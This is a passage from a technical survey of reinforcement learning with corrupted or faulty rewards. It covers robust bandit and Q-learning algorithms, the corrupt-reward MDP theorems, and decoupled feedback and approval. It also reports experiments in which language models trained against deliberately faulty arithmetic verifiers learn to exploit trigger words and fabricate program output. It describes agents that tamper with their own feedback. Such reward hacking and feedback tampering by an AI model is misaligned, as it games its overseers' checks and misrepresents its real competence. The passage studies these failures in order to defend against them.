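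The lower bound depends on measuring regret in true rewards. If regret is measured in the altered rewards instead, Exp3, an algorithm designed for rewards that an adversary controls completely, keeps it to the order of √T at any level of corruption. Gupta and colleagues explain that under the coin-tossing attack, Exp3 offsets its losses in the uncorrupted rounds with gains in the corrupted ones, but those gains exist only in the observed rewards.

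### A policy-gradient alternative

BARBAR and BARBAT plan their exploration in blocks, which is unlike the gradual updates that train language models. Liu, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*, studied an algorithm closer to those updates. SAMBA keeps a probability for each arm and adjusts it a little after every reward. A reward from the current favourite lowers the probabilities of the other arms, and a reward from any other arm raises that arm's own. The average change in the probability p of an arm other than the favourite is

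α × p² × (that arm's average reward − the favourite's average reward)

where α is the step size. Once the best arm is the favourite, all the others shrink.

Corrupting the rewards of one round by c changes the difference in brackets by at most 2c. Liu and colleagues show that, while the best arm is the favourite, SAMBA needs about 4c ÷ Δ rounds on average to undo the effect. Here Δ is the smallest gap. Their bound on the regret is of the order of

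K × (log T) ÷ Δ + C ÷ Δ

The first term has one fewer logarithm than BARBAR's. Liu and colleagues call the result asymptotically optimal, which is true only if the gap Δ is fixed. If the gap is 0.01, C ÷ Δ is 100 times the lower bound. The proof also requires α to be less than Δ ÷ (r* − Δ), where r* is the best arm's average reward, so the designer needs a rough idea of the gap before learning begins.

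In simulations of 100,000 rounds, Liu and colleagues used a corruption budget of 3,000 in consecutive rounds, starting a quarter of the way through. With six arms, SAMBA's average regret was 630, compared with 1,474 for the fast and slow pair and 2,011 for BARBAR. With 30 arms, the averages were 3,534, 12,661 and 10,695, respectively. The attacks followed a fixed schedule, and a regret of 630 is far below the budget of 3,000, so the simulations compare the algorithms under moderate attacks and provide little evidence about the worst case.

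Another family of algorithms achieves the better term from each bound, with a corruption term of C and a single logarithm. But these algorithms solve an optimization problem in every round, and one of them took 1,733 seconds per run in Liu and colleagues' tests, compared with 2.3 seconds for SAMBA.

### A run of 100,000 rounds

Suppose there are ten arms, nine of which have a gap of 0.5. An agent that always chose a bad arm would have a regret of 50,000 after 100,000 rounds, so a bound above 50,000 gives no information. The table sets every hidden constant to 1 and compares corruption budgets (C) of 100 and 10,000. The learning term is what remains of the bound when C is zero.

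| Algorithm | Learning term | Corruption term, C = 100 | Corruption term, C = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layers (Lykouris and colleagues) | 2,900 | 249,000 | 24.9 million |
| BARBAR (Gupta and colleagues) | 3,400 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| BARBAT (Hu and Chen) | 2,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| SAMBA (Liu and colleagues) | 230 | 200 | 20,000 |

With a corruption budget of 100, corruption adds little to BARBAT's bound and nearly doubles SAMBA's, which is still the lowest of the four. With a budget of 10,000, the corruption term dominates every bound, and only BARBAT's and SAMBA's are still non-vacuous. The corruption term exceeds the learning term above a budget of about 2,900 for BARBAT and 115 for SAMBA.

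The true constants are much larger than 1. The published version of BARBAR multiplies the number of pulls of each arm by 1,024 and by a further logarithm. With ten arms and a failure probability of 1/T, its first epoch, which pulls all arms equally often, would last about 190,000 rounds, longer than the whole run. BARBAT's first epoch would last about 39,000. Liu and colleagues must have used smaller constants for BARBAR in their simulations, because its regret was far lower than it would have been with equal pulls throughout. The theory is therefore a reliable guide to how the added regret grows with C, but it gives no usable figure for a run of this length.

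### When actions change the situation

In a Markov decision process, an action affects both the reward and the state, or situation, the agent faces next. A policy picks an action for every state. An agent cannot treat each policy as a bandit arm and test them one at a time, because even ten states with four actions each allow 4¹⁰ policies, more than a million. It has to use each episode, or rollout, to judge many policies at once.

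*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) extended the study of adversarial corruption to episodic reinforcement learning. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports the earlier paper's regret bound as order C√T + C², where T is the number of episodes and C is the number of corrupted episodes. For 100,000 episodes, 100 of them corrupted, that is about 41,600, before factors for the number of states and actions. If the reward per episode is at most 1, the bound allows the agent to lose over 40 percent of the maximum possible reward when 0.1 percent of episodes are corrupted.

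The 2021 paper replaces the product with the sum √T + C, as Gupta and colleagues did for bandits. With the same simplifications, the sum is about 416. The paper's algorithm for an adversary who commits first builds on BARBAR and keeps trying options that look poor. A separate algorithm handles an adversary who sees the agent's action or policy before deciding what to corrupt. According to the paper, the regret bound should be larger in that case.

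### When a fraction of the rewards is corrupt

Q-learning, one of the oldest reinforcement learning methods, estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. This is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. After receiving a reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent updates its estimate:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × highest Q in state s′]

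The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts.

Maity and Mitra first prove that if an adversary corrupts each iteration with probability ε, Q-learning still converges, but to the values that would be correct for the corrupted rewards. Suppose one action has a true reward of 1 and the other −1, and both lead to equally good states. The adversary replaces 1 percent of the first action's rewards with −199 and 1 percent of the second's with 199. The average rewards become −1 and 1, so the agent learns to prefer the worse action, and more data only reinforces the mistake. By using larger fake rewards, the adversary can make the error in the learned Q-values arbitrarily large.

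This attack needs rewards far outside the true range. If the agent knows that true rewards lie between −1 and 1 and clips the rewards it observes to that range, the same 1 percent can move each average by at most 0.02.

Maity and Mitra's robust version also works when the true rewards have no known range, as long as the designer knows limits on their average and variance. In each iteration, for every state and action, it does the following:

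1. It takes all the rewards observed so far for that state and action and splits them into two halves.
2. In the first half, it finds a low and a high cutoff, each a little more than a fraction 8ε from its end of the sorted rewards.
3. In the second half, it moves any reward beyond a cutoff to that cutoff, and then takes the average.
4. It limits the size of this average as a further safeguard and uses the result in place of r in the update.

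In the example, both cutoffs for the first action are 1, so the fake rewards of −199 become 1 and the estimate is exact. The method requires ε to be known and below 1/16, where the two cutoffs would meet. It also requires a fresh sample of every action in every state at every iteration, which a simulator can provide but ordinary experience cannot.

With high probability, the largest error in Q after T iterations is at most of the order of

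(starting error) ÷ T + (log factors) × r̄ ÷ [(1 − γ)^(5/2) × √T] + r̄ × √ε ÷ (1 − γ)

where r̄ limits the size of the rewards. The first two terms shrink as data accumulates. The third does not contain T. With r̄ = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, it equals 1 (times a constant), on a scale where values can reach 10. Halving it requires a quarter of the corruption, and no amount of extra data will do instead.

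A simple example shows where such a floor comes from. One action always gives a reward of 0, and another gives 10 once in 100 tries and otherwise 0, so its average reward is 0.1. An adversary who may alter 1 percent of the rewards can change every 10 to 0. The agent then receives only zeros from both actions and cannot tell which is better, however often it tries them. The hidden difference of 0.1 equals √ε, where ε = 0.01 is the fraction of rewards the adversary may alter.

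Maity and Mitra conjecture that a floor of this order is unavoidable for bounded rewards as well, but their argument is informal and the conjecture seems too pessimistic. If rewards are known to lie between −r̄ and r̄, cutting off values outside that range and taking a plain average limits the error in the average to 2εr̄ plus sampling noise. The remaining floor is proportional to ε, and at ε = 0.01 and r̄ = 1 it is 0.02 instead of 0.1.

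The trimming also works poorly for rewards that are either 0 or 1, such as a unit test's result, because it cannot distinguish a false 1 from a true one. If an action succeeds in 3 percent of attempts and ε is 0.01, every success lies beyond the upper cutoff, and the estimator turns it into a 0. The agent would then lose the rare successes it has to learn from early in training.

### Faults that never end

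A budget measures how much an adversary changes the rewards, but not whether the changes mislead the agent. If a verifier flips 20 percent of its verdicts at random, C is at least 20,000 over 100,000 rounds and grows in proportion to T. Gupta and colleagues' bound for corruption at a constant rate η also contains a term ηT. Yet random flips only multiply every gap by J, which is 0.6 here, so an ordinary algorithm still finds the best arm, and its regret grows only logarithmically. The worst-case bound therefore greatly overstates the regret that such errors cause.

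Corruption from a permanent shortcut also counts toward C, but C can then grow so large that the guarantee allows the agent to take the shortcut in every round. Suppose an uncorrupted arm gives a reward of 0.6, and a second arm has a true reward of 0 but always shows 0.9. Every round adds 0.9 to C, whether or not the agent pulls the faulty arm. After 100,000 rounds, C is 90,000, while the largest possible regret is 60,000, so an agent that pulls the faulty arm every time still satisfies the guarantee. Both numbers grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so the same is true of longer runs.

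Lykouris and colleagues also give a finer bound, in which each arm's term depends only on the larger of its own corruption and the best arm's. This bound stays meaningful for the sound arms, but the faulty arm's term still grows with T. Trimming outliers doesn't help either, because every observation of the faulty arm is 0.9. In Maity and Mitra's model, which samples every arm in every iteration, ε would be 1.

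The bounds are informative when someone eventually repairs the fault. If an engineer corrects the second arm's score after 1,000 rounds, C stops growing at 900. BARBAT's corruption term then stays of that order however long the run continues, whereas active arm elimination may already have permanently discarded the correctly scored arm.

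## The view that exploitable errors make further training harmful

A corruption budget is of little use against a permanent fault, such as the CoastRunners targets that gave points on every lap.

Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that receives only rewards cannot always tell a corrupted reward from a sound one, however many rewards it collects. Egashira and colleagues show that language models trained on some kinds of faulty rewards lose abilities they had before training. These two results are the strongest evidence that more of the same data cannot overcome some kinds of corruption.

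### The corrupt-reward Markov decision process

Everitt and colleagues add one ingredient to the ordinary Markov decision process. Their corrupt-reward version consists of:

- a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule for how each action leads from one state to the next;
- a true reward R(s) for each state s, between 0 and 1;
- a corruption function C_s for each state, which turns the true reward into the observed one.

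The observed reward in state s is therefore C_s(R(s)), where the corruption function C_s is unrelated to the budget C. In an uncorrupted state, C_s leaves the reward unchanged. In the shower that short-circuits the house robot's sensor, C_s turns every reward into 1. The function never changes, so a state that gives a false reading once will give the same one on every visit.

The agent observes its state and a reward, but not R or C_s. It is given only a class of worlds that includes the real one. Everitt and colleagues judge an agent by its worst-case regret, which is its highest regret in any world of the class.

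### Two worlds with the same rewards

If the designers know nothing about how the reward might be wrong, every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Under this assumption, the no-free-lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues shows that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with another in which the true rewards are reversed but the agent observes the same rewards.

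Take any world with true reward R(s) and corruption function C_s. In its mirror image, the true reward is 1 − R(s), so the best states become the worst. The mirror image's corruption function first undoes this reversal and then does what the original did: C′_s(x) = C_s(1 − x). The observed reward in the mirror image is

C′_s(1 − R(s)) = C_s(R(s))

which is the same as in the original world. The agent receives identical rewards in both worlds, so it behaves identically in both.

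Over T rounds in the original world, let G be the agent's expected true reward, M the best policy's and m the worst policy's. In the mirror image, each round is worth 1 minus its original value, so the agent earns T − G and the best policy earns T − m. The agent's regret is

M − G in the original world

(T − m) − (T − G) = G − m in the mirror image

The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m) ÷ 2 or more. M − m is the regret of the worst policy in the original world, so applying the argument to the world where M − m is largest proves the theorem. The proof holds for any T, so a longer run doesn't lower the bound.

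Everitt and colleagues apply this to the house robot. The robot may suspect that the high reading in the shower is false, but its experience also fits the explanation that the reading for baking cakes is false instead.

With many states, the worst-case loss is larger than the factor of two suggests. If the agent can move freely among n states, its observations are compatible with a true reward of 1 in the state it visits least and 0 everywhere else. It spends at most 1/n of its time in that state, so it loses an average of at least 1 − 1/n per round. An agent that ignores its rewards and picks states uniformly at random has the same worst-case guarantee.

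The pairing argument also applies to the theory of random errors. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a verifier rewards A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent of the time. If A is correct, both error rates are 20 percent and J is 0.6. If B is correct, both error rates are 80 percent and J is −0.6. The rewards look the same either way. Rad and colleagues show that a model learns when J is above zero, but designers cannot confirm that it is from the rewards alone, however many they collect. They need other evidence, such as a few answers checked by hand.

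### Limited corruption in an easy world

Everitt and colleagues don't find their theorem surprising, because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between the observed reward and the true one. They therefore turn to a much milder problem, in which two sets of assumptions help the agent.

Under the limited-corruption assumption, some states are guaranteed to be uncorrupted, such as those in the lab where the designers built the robot. At most q of the remaining, "risky" states are corrupt. Because q is a limit on states rather than rounds, a permanent fault in one state counts only once towards it.

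They considered a different limit, that the observed reward is always close to the true one, but rejected it because all their examples, including the lagoon and the shower, violate it.

The easy-environment assumption has three parts:

- The agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent.
- It can stay in any state as long as it likes.
- High true rewards are common. For every number δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ. At least half of them, for example, have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

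Few real tasks satisfy the second part. This doesn't weaken a negative result, because an agent that fails under these conditions had more help than it would normally get.

### An agent that reasons about corruption

An obvious response to a faulty reward is to design an agent that accounts for possible errors in its reward. Everitt and colleagues study an idealized version. The agent starts with a prior probability for every possible world and updates these probabilities with each observation. It maximizes expected true reward, using observed rewards only as evidence. If a high reward reading is probably false under the updated probabilities, the agent avoids that state.

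This agent can still do almost as badly as possible. For any number n ≥ 2 of risky states, some class of worlds satisfies every assumption above, yet the agent's worst-case regret per round in it approaches 1 − 1/n. An agent that maximizes observed reward does equally badly. The proof requires the reasoning agent to prefer one state to all others once it has seen all the readings, which is true for almost every prior.

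For example, a robot might have explored all five rooms in its environment, at most two of which have corrupted rewards.

| Room | Observed reward | True reward if no room is corrupt | True reward if A and E are corrupt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| E | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Suppose the robot considers only these two worlds and gives the first a probability of 0.9. Its expected true reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 in room E and 0.28 in room A, so it settles in room E. If A and E are corrupt, it earns 0.2 per round when it could earn 1. Its regret is then 800 after 1,000 rounds and 80,000 after 100,000.

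The robot learns nothing from the extra rounds. Each visit to room E gives another reading of 1.0, which is certain in both worlds, so the probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.1. A robot suspicious enough to give the first world a probability below 0.5 doesn't avoid the problem either, because it settles in room A and loses 0.8 per round if no room is corrupt.

The example needs two corrupt rooms. If E were the only one, the robot could deduce that the reading in E was correct. A true reward below 1 in E would leave no room with a true reward of 1, and the third part of the easy-environment assumption rules that out. With two corrupt rooms, the high true reward may be in A, where the reading does not show it.

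The states whose rewards are guaranteed to be uncorrupted do not help either. In the proof, they all have the lowest reward, and visiting them provides no information about the risky states. The remedy Everitt and colleagues propose, decoupled feedback, is a different kind of data.

A defender of the reasoning agent can object that the worst case is a harsh test. If the robot's prior is accurate, A and E are corrupt only one time in ten, and its average loss is 0.08 per round. No other robot with the same information could do better on average.

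How much this objection helps depends on how well the prior reflects the effect of optimization. Suppose each state has a 1 percent chance of being corrupt, corrupt states always read 1, and sound states never read above 0.9. An agent that looks for the highest reading among 100 states then has a 63 percent chance of ending up in a corrupt one. If it searches 1,000 states, that chance rises above 99.99 percent, even though each state is no more likely to be corrupt.

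In a simulation by Everitt and colleagues, a Q-learning agent moved around a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. Goal tiles were worth 0.9 and empty tiles 0.1. After a million steps with one goal tile, the agent's average observed reward was 0.92 and its average true reward was 0.0085. Standing still on an empty tile would have earned over ten times as much true reward. With four goal tiles, the agent's average true reward was only 0.0092.

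### Planting errors in an arithmetic checker

A language model starts reinforcement learning with far more knowledge than a grid agent, and it can generalize from one problem to another. To test whether permanent faults still do comparable damage, Egashira and colleagues planted one fault at a time in a correct arithmetic checker.

The experiment used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to train two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. A full run had 500 steps, each with 64 new problems and four rollouts per problem, for a total of 128,000 rollouts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 new problems after training.

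| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the correct one | 66.9 | 50.8 |
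| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors lowered Qwen's score by less than four points, even at a rate of 50 percent. Egashira and colleagues classify the effect of random errors as a delay, although OLMo trained with 50 percent false negatives was still 13.5 points behind the clean run when training stopped.

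Systematic false negatives also mostly delayed learning, because a model can learn to avoid them. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic.

Most of the systematic false positives had a lasting effect. If the correct answer is 1043.9201, a verifier with a 10 percent tolerance accepts anything from about 940 to 1,148. Both models soon gave answers in that range almost every time. Nearly every rollout then received the same reward, which left training almost nothing to reinforce. Making the tolerance ten times wider lowered final accuracy by only two to four points, because the narrower tolerance already left little to learn from.

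Qwen's measured gain under the "Certainly" fault depends on the baseline. Before training, the model answered 20.6 percent of problems correctly at the sampling temperature used in training and 53.3 percent at a lower temperature, which makes outputs less random. Training with the fault achieved about two-thirds of the clean run's gain when measured from the first baseline and about one-third when measured from the second.

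The "python" fault left Qwen far below either baseline and did a different kind of damage from the "Certainly" fault. Given 16 attempts per problem, the model trained on "Certainly" solved 90 percent of problems at least once, almost the same as the 91 percent after clean training, so it could still do the arithmetic but less reliably. The model trained on "python" solved only 4 percent in 16 attempts, compared with at least 86 percent before training.

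Egashira and colleagues saw the same pattern when they repeated the main runs with each of three random seeds and when they trained a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo for 250 steps. Two other training algorithms gave similar results, except that under one of them, accuracy with a tolerance fault levelled off and then began to fall at about step 200, so a plateau isn't always stable.

### Why one word stalls training and another destroys it

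Under the "Certainly" fault, the models opened with the rewarded word and then mostly reasoned correctly. Under the "python" fault, they wrote a short program and made up its output because they couldn't run it. In one example, the model gave −33.054 as the answer to a sum that comes to 79.637.

Gupta and Joshi note that the theory of random errors has no counterpart yet for errors that depend on the output. A simple calculation nevertheless accounts for much of the pattern. Divide the model's outputs into those that contain the trigger, the feature that the faulty verifier rewards, and those that don't. Let a₁ be the accuracy of outputs with the trigger and a₀ the accuracy of outputs without it. If the verifier accepts a wrong output containing the trigger with probability p, and makes no other errors, the average observed rewards are

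a₁ + p × (1 − a₁) with the trigger

a₀ without the trigger

Training favours the trigger as long as the first number is larger. When p is 1, the first number is always 1, so training favours the trigger until every output without it is correct, regardless of how accurate the outputs with it are.

It does determine the model's final accuracy. Once every output contains the trigger, every reward is 1 and every advantage is zero, so training stops and accuracy remains at a₁. This value was moderate for "Certainly", which is compatible with correct arithmetic, and close to zero for "python". The calculation simplifies by treating the two accuracies as separate, although a network uses the same parameters for both kinds of output.

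Egashira and colleagues also tested a less reliable version of the "python" fault, in which the verifier accepted only some of the wrong answers containing the word. When it accepted 80 percent of these answers, training was much slower than with a clean reward but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and then partly recovered. At 50 percent, the models didn't exploit the fault, and training was only slightly slower than with a clean reward.

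The calculation suggests why. With a₁ close to zero, training favours the trigger only while a₀ is below p. Both models began with an accuracy of about 20 percent, so the trigger had the advantage at first even at p = 0.5, but honest answers earned more than "python" once they were right more than half the time. At p = 0.8, honest answers had to be right more than 80 percent of the time to earn more. That was possible, but the trigger had much longer to spread first, and at p = 1 honest answers could never earn more.

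### Predicting the outcome from the untrained model

If the harm depends on the behaviour that comes with a trigger, it might be predictable before training. Egashira and colleagues propose a measure called conditional advantage. They score the model's outputs with a correct verifier, compute each output's advantage within its group, and average the advantages of the outputs that contain the trigger.

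In a group of eight rollouts with three correct answers, each correct answer has an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. If the trigger appears in two correct answers and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1.29 + 1.29 − 0.77) ÷ 3 ≈ +0.60. If it appears in one correct answer and two wrong ones, the result is about −0.08, which means that outputs with the trigger are worse than average.

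They tested the measure on three-word phrases that OLMo already used in 5 to 15 percent of its outputs. They trained a separate model for each of about 60 phrases, with a verifier that accepted any output containing the phrase. Four of the results were:

| Rewarded phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | Negative | 2% |
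| "let me verify" | 5.9% | Negative | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | Positive | 72% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | Positive | 68% |

The model trained on "reason step by" kept repeating its instructions and never gave an answer. The model trained on "let me verify" dropped the phrase and learned arithmetic almost as well as with a clean reward. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct reasoning, and accuracy then levelled off.

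Gupta and Joshi summarize the finding by saying that the drop in accuracy follows the product of a trigger's conditional advantage and its initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues name both factors but don't multiply them, and the four examples don't follow the product. The product is most negative for "reason step by", which fits, but it is next most negative for "let me verify", which did the least harm of the four. The two factors work better as a rough classification. A frequent trigger with a negative conditional advantage tends to cause collapse, a trigger with a positive one tends to cause a plateau, and a rare trigger with a negative one tends to fade.

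Egashira and colleagues attribute the fading triggers to the lack of reinforcement from correct answers. This explanation is incomplete, because the faulty verifier rewards every output that contains the phrase, which directly encourages the phrase. More likely, the model learns to answer correctly without the phrase before the phrase has time to spread. Once those answers are nearly always right, the phrase brings almost no extra reward.

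Gupta and Joshi also use low conditional advantage to explain why the models ignored the "python" fault when it worked only half the time. This cannot be the reason, because the measure uses the correct verifier's scores and so doesn't depend on how often the faulty verifier accepts the trigger. A usable predictor would have to include that probability as a third factor.

The evidence for the predictor has other gaps. Each phrase had only one training run, and 18 of the runs reached a time limit before their planned 300 steps. "Rare" here means about one output in 20, so the experiment did not test shortcuts that a model finds once in 10,000 attempts. The authors chose phrases partly because single words gave a less consistent trend. They also report that training can collapse completely even when the initial false-positive rate is very low, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that rare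 harmful triggers fade.

### Equal error rates with opposite outcomes

Suppose three verifiers each accept 10 percent of an untrained model's wrong answers and never reject a correct one. An audit of that model's outputs would give all three the same J of 0.9. The first verifier makes its errors at random, the second accepts answers that contain a harmless opening word, and the third accepts answers that contain made-up program output. According to the calculation above, a model trained with the first verifier approaches clean accuracy, one trained with the second stalls, and one trained with the third collapses.

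Removing some of a verifier's errors can make it more harmful. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepts answers close to the correct one and changed it to accept near misses only above the correct answer, or only below it. The new verifier accepted a strict subset of the wrong answers that the old one did, but the models trained with it ended up worse, especially OLMo. They suggest that a one-sided tolerance steadily pushes the model towards overestimating or underestimating.

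The starting model also matters. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the fault that ruined the other models had no effect on it. But the tolerance fault affected it more severely. Its accuracy declined at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.01 percent, possibly because it could already produce nearly correct answers and exact ones earned little extra reward.

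Some false positives are hard for any model to exploit. When the verifier accepted wrong answers whose length fell within a certain range, the false-positive rate usually stayed below 30 percent and training was merely slower. The exception was a range around 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which is about the length answers reach under clean training anyway.

Faults can also interact. In one experiment, the verifier accepted any answer containing "Certainly" but rejected every answer in English, even if it contained the word. Qwen switched to Chinese, stopped using "Certainly" and learned the task after a delay. OLMo collapsed completely under the same verifier, although the "Certainly" fault alone had only made it plateau.

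### How much planted triggers can show

The main objection to these experiments is that the experimenters planted the faults themselves, in a simple task. A verifier that accepts every answer containing a common word is unusually easy to exploit, because the model already uses the word and is rewarded for it every time. Real faults may be rarer, harder to trigger or less consistent. The result at p = 0.5 supports this objection, since a fault that worked only half the time did almost no harm.

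Egashira and colleagues accept much of this. They planted simple faults to isolate each one's effect. They note that real verifiers may have several interacting faults, which can depend on the problem as well as the answer, and they call for tests on programming, formal reasoning and tasks graded against written criteria.

Some naturally occurring faults support this view and others do not. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that accepted some answers merely because they began with a phrase that usually introduces reasoning. After training against this judge, 94 percent of the policy's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". In another study they survey, incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by about eight points, but accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed, and the number of wrongly rewarded programs did not increase over 800 steps.

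## The view that trusted or decoupled feedback should carry the cost

If two worlds produce identical rewards, as in the no-free-lunch theorem, an agent cannot learn which world it is in by collecting more of those rewards. Some researchers conclude that designers should use a different kind of information to achieve robustness. On this view, robustness requires labels, expert judgements or proof checks, and the number of extra rollouts matters less.

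### Observing a state from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. If the reading it gets there is too high, it has no other evidence about that state's reward. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled reinforcement learning as a remedy. At each step, the agent receives a reading of the reward for a randomly chosen state, not necessarily its current one. Some readings may be blank, because some states can't be observed from others.

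In this model, corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives a reading. The house robot may get false readings about everything while it stands in the shower, but in the kitchen it can still get a correct reading about the shower, for instance by asking a person.

As before, some states may be guaranteed safe, and at most q of the others are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can then learn the true reward of every state, provided that each one is observable from either

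- at least one state known to be safe, or
- more than 2q states.

One reading from a safe state is enough to establish the true reward. Without a safe state, the agent takes a majority vote among the readings, of which at most q can be wrong. The correct readings all agree because they equal the true reward.

The robot with five rooms shows how the vote works. At most two rooms are corrupt, so q is 2 and the vote needs five observers. Suppose again that A and E are the corrupt rooms and that room E has a true reward of 0.2. In the worst case, both corrupt rooms give the same false reading about it:

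| Where the robot is | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading about room E | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Three matching readings cannot all be false, so room E must be worth 0.2. If the robot could not observe room E from D, the readings would be split two against two, and it could not tell which pair was right. With only three observers, the two false readings could outnumber the true one.

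The vote also shows that A and E are corrupt. The robot can then ignore readings from those states, and a single reading from B, C or D is enough for any other room. Everitt and colleagues mention that excluding corrupt states step by step, as here, slightly weakens the condition.

The agent that reasoned about corruption could lose 0.8 per round forever with ordinary feedback, but the same kind of agent's average regret per round falls towards zero when it receives decoupled feedback that meets the condition.

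Everitt and colleagues also give an upper limit on the expected number of steps the agent needs to learn all the true rewards:

4 × D × A^(2D) × S³

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and D the diameter, which is the expected travel time between the two states furthest apart. For five rooms, each one step from the others, the limit is 4 × 1 × 5² × 5³ = 12,500 steps. A robot that picks its next room at random would collect all 25 combinations of location and described room in about 95 steps on average. For a five-by-five grid with four moves, the limit is about 2 × 10¹⁵ steps. The formula proves that the learning time is finite, but it is too loose to be a useful estimate of sample complexity.

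### Which feedback meets the condition

Everitt and colleagues apply the condition to several existing proposals. In one version of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a person occasionally evaluates a situation carefully. The agent can receive these evaluations in the lab, which is a safe state. In another proposal, the agent learns values from stories. It can hear stories in many places, and they can describe almost any state, so a majority vote is realistic.

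Learning by watching a person is less secure, because the person's actions mostly provide information about nearby states. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, an agent watches a person in a world with two states. In the second state, it always sees the person choose the action that tends to keep them there. Either the person wants to stay, or the agent misperceives the person's actions in that state. Both explanations predict the same movements between the states, and nothing the agent sees in the first state helps decide between them. If the agent considers misperception less likely and is wrong, it stays in the second, worse state forever. Changing the type of data therefore does not help unless some of the data comes from an uncorrupted source.

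The assumption behind the theorem suits faulty sensors better than faulty verifiers. A verifier that accepts every answer containing "Certainly" makes that mistake every time it checks such an answer, so asking it five times does not produce five independent votes. Voting among several different verifiers could work, but only if few of them share the fault. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language-model judges made such similar errors that they were worth about two independent votes. If all nine accept the same kind of wrong answer, q is nine and the vote fails.

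### Scoring an action the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turns decoupling into a training algorithm. It addresses tampering, in which an agent's actions alter the feedback it receives. For example, a personal assistant trained on user satisfaction might learn to make its users easier to please.

Their method replaces reward with approval, a supervisor's score for an action in the current state. The score already takes the action's long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to pick the action with the highest approval now. Each step of the policy-gradient version works as follows:

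1. The agent samples an action from its policy and takes it.
2. It independently samples a second action, called the query, from the same policy.
3. The supervisor scores the query. What the agent receives may differ from that score, because the action it took may have tampered with the feedback.
4. The update changes the policy according to the score of the query.

If the query were always the same as the action taken, this would be an ordinary policy gradient trained on approval.

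Suppose tampering adds an amount c to whatever score the supervisor gives. With k for the query, the expected update is the average of

[approval of k + c] × ∇ log π(k)

The part that contains c is the average of c × ∇ log π(k). Since c depends on the action taken, and the agent drew the query independently, this equals

(average of c) × (average of ∇ log π(k))

The second factor is zero because weighting each ∇ log π(k) by π(k) and adding them up gives the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, which is always 1. The corruption therefore cancels, and the expected update is the same as it would be with uncorrupted approval.

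For example, an agent might choose between working, which has an approval of 1, and tampering, which has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to the next score. An ordinary agent receives a score of 1 after working and 10 after tampering, so it learns to tamper. If a decoupled agent currently tampers half the time, the corruption adds an average of 5 to the scores for both actions. It then receives an average of 6 for queries about working and 5 for queries about tampering, which preserves the true difference of 1.

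Uesato and colleagues tested agents with random initial preferences in a small world with exactly these numbers. The decoupled policy-gradient agent favoured the right action more than 80 percent of the time in 95 of 100 runs, while the version without decoupling never did.

Their Q-learning version needed a further correction. The action and the query are independent at any given step, but they become correlated over a whole run because both follow a changing policy. When the policy favours tampering, the agent both tampers and asks about tampering more often, so those queries tend to coincide with inflated scores. The correction makes each update larger if the query was unlikely. With it, the agent favoured the right action in 98 percent of runs by the same standard, compared with 15 percent without it.

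### When the corruption does not cancel

The proof requires that c does not depend on the query, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong an assumption for many real settings. The assumption fails if an action can raise the feedback specifically about itself. The "Certainly" fault also violates it, because the verifier's false reward depends on the output being scored. If the agent submits such an output as a query, the update still reinforces it. Decoupled approval therefore protects against an agent that interferes with its feedback, but not against a supervisor or verifier that misjudges the query.

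The requirement that corruption be additive seems less important. Suppose tampering replaces each score it affects with the same constant. By the same algebra, the tampered steps contribute nothing on average, and the remaining steps still update the agent in the right direction. An agent that tampers half the time would learn at half speed. If it always tampered, it would learn nothing, as Uesato and colleagues point out for feedback that is always constant.

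The method also assumes that the supervisor's approval is accurate. Accurate approval may be harder to give than accurate ordinary feedback, because the supervisor has to imagine the consequences of an action that nobody took.

### The apple-gathering experiment

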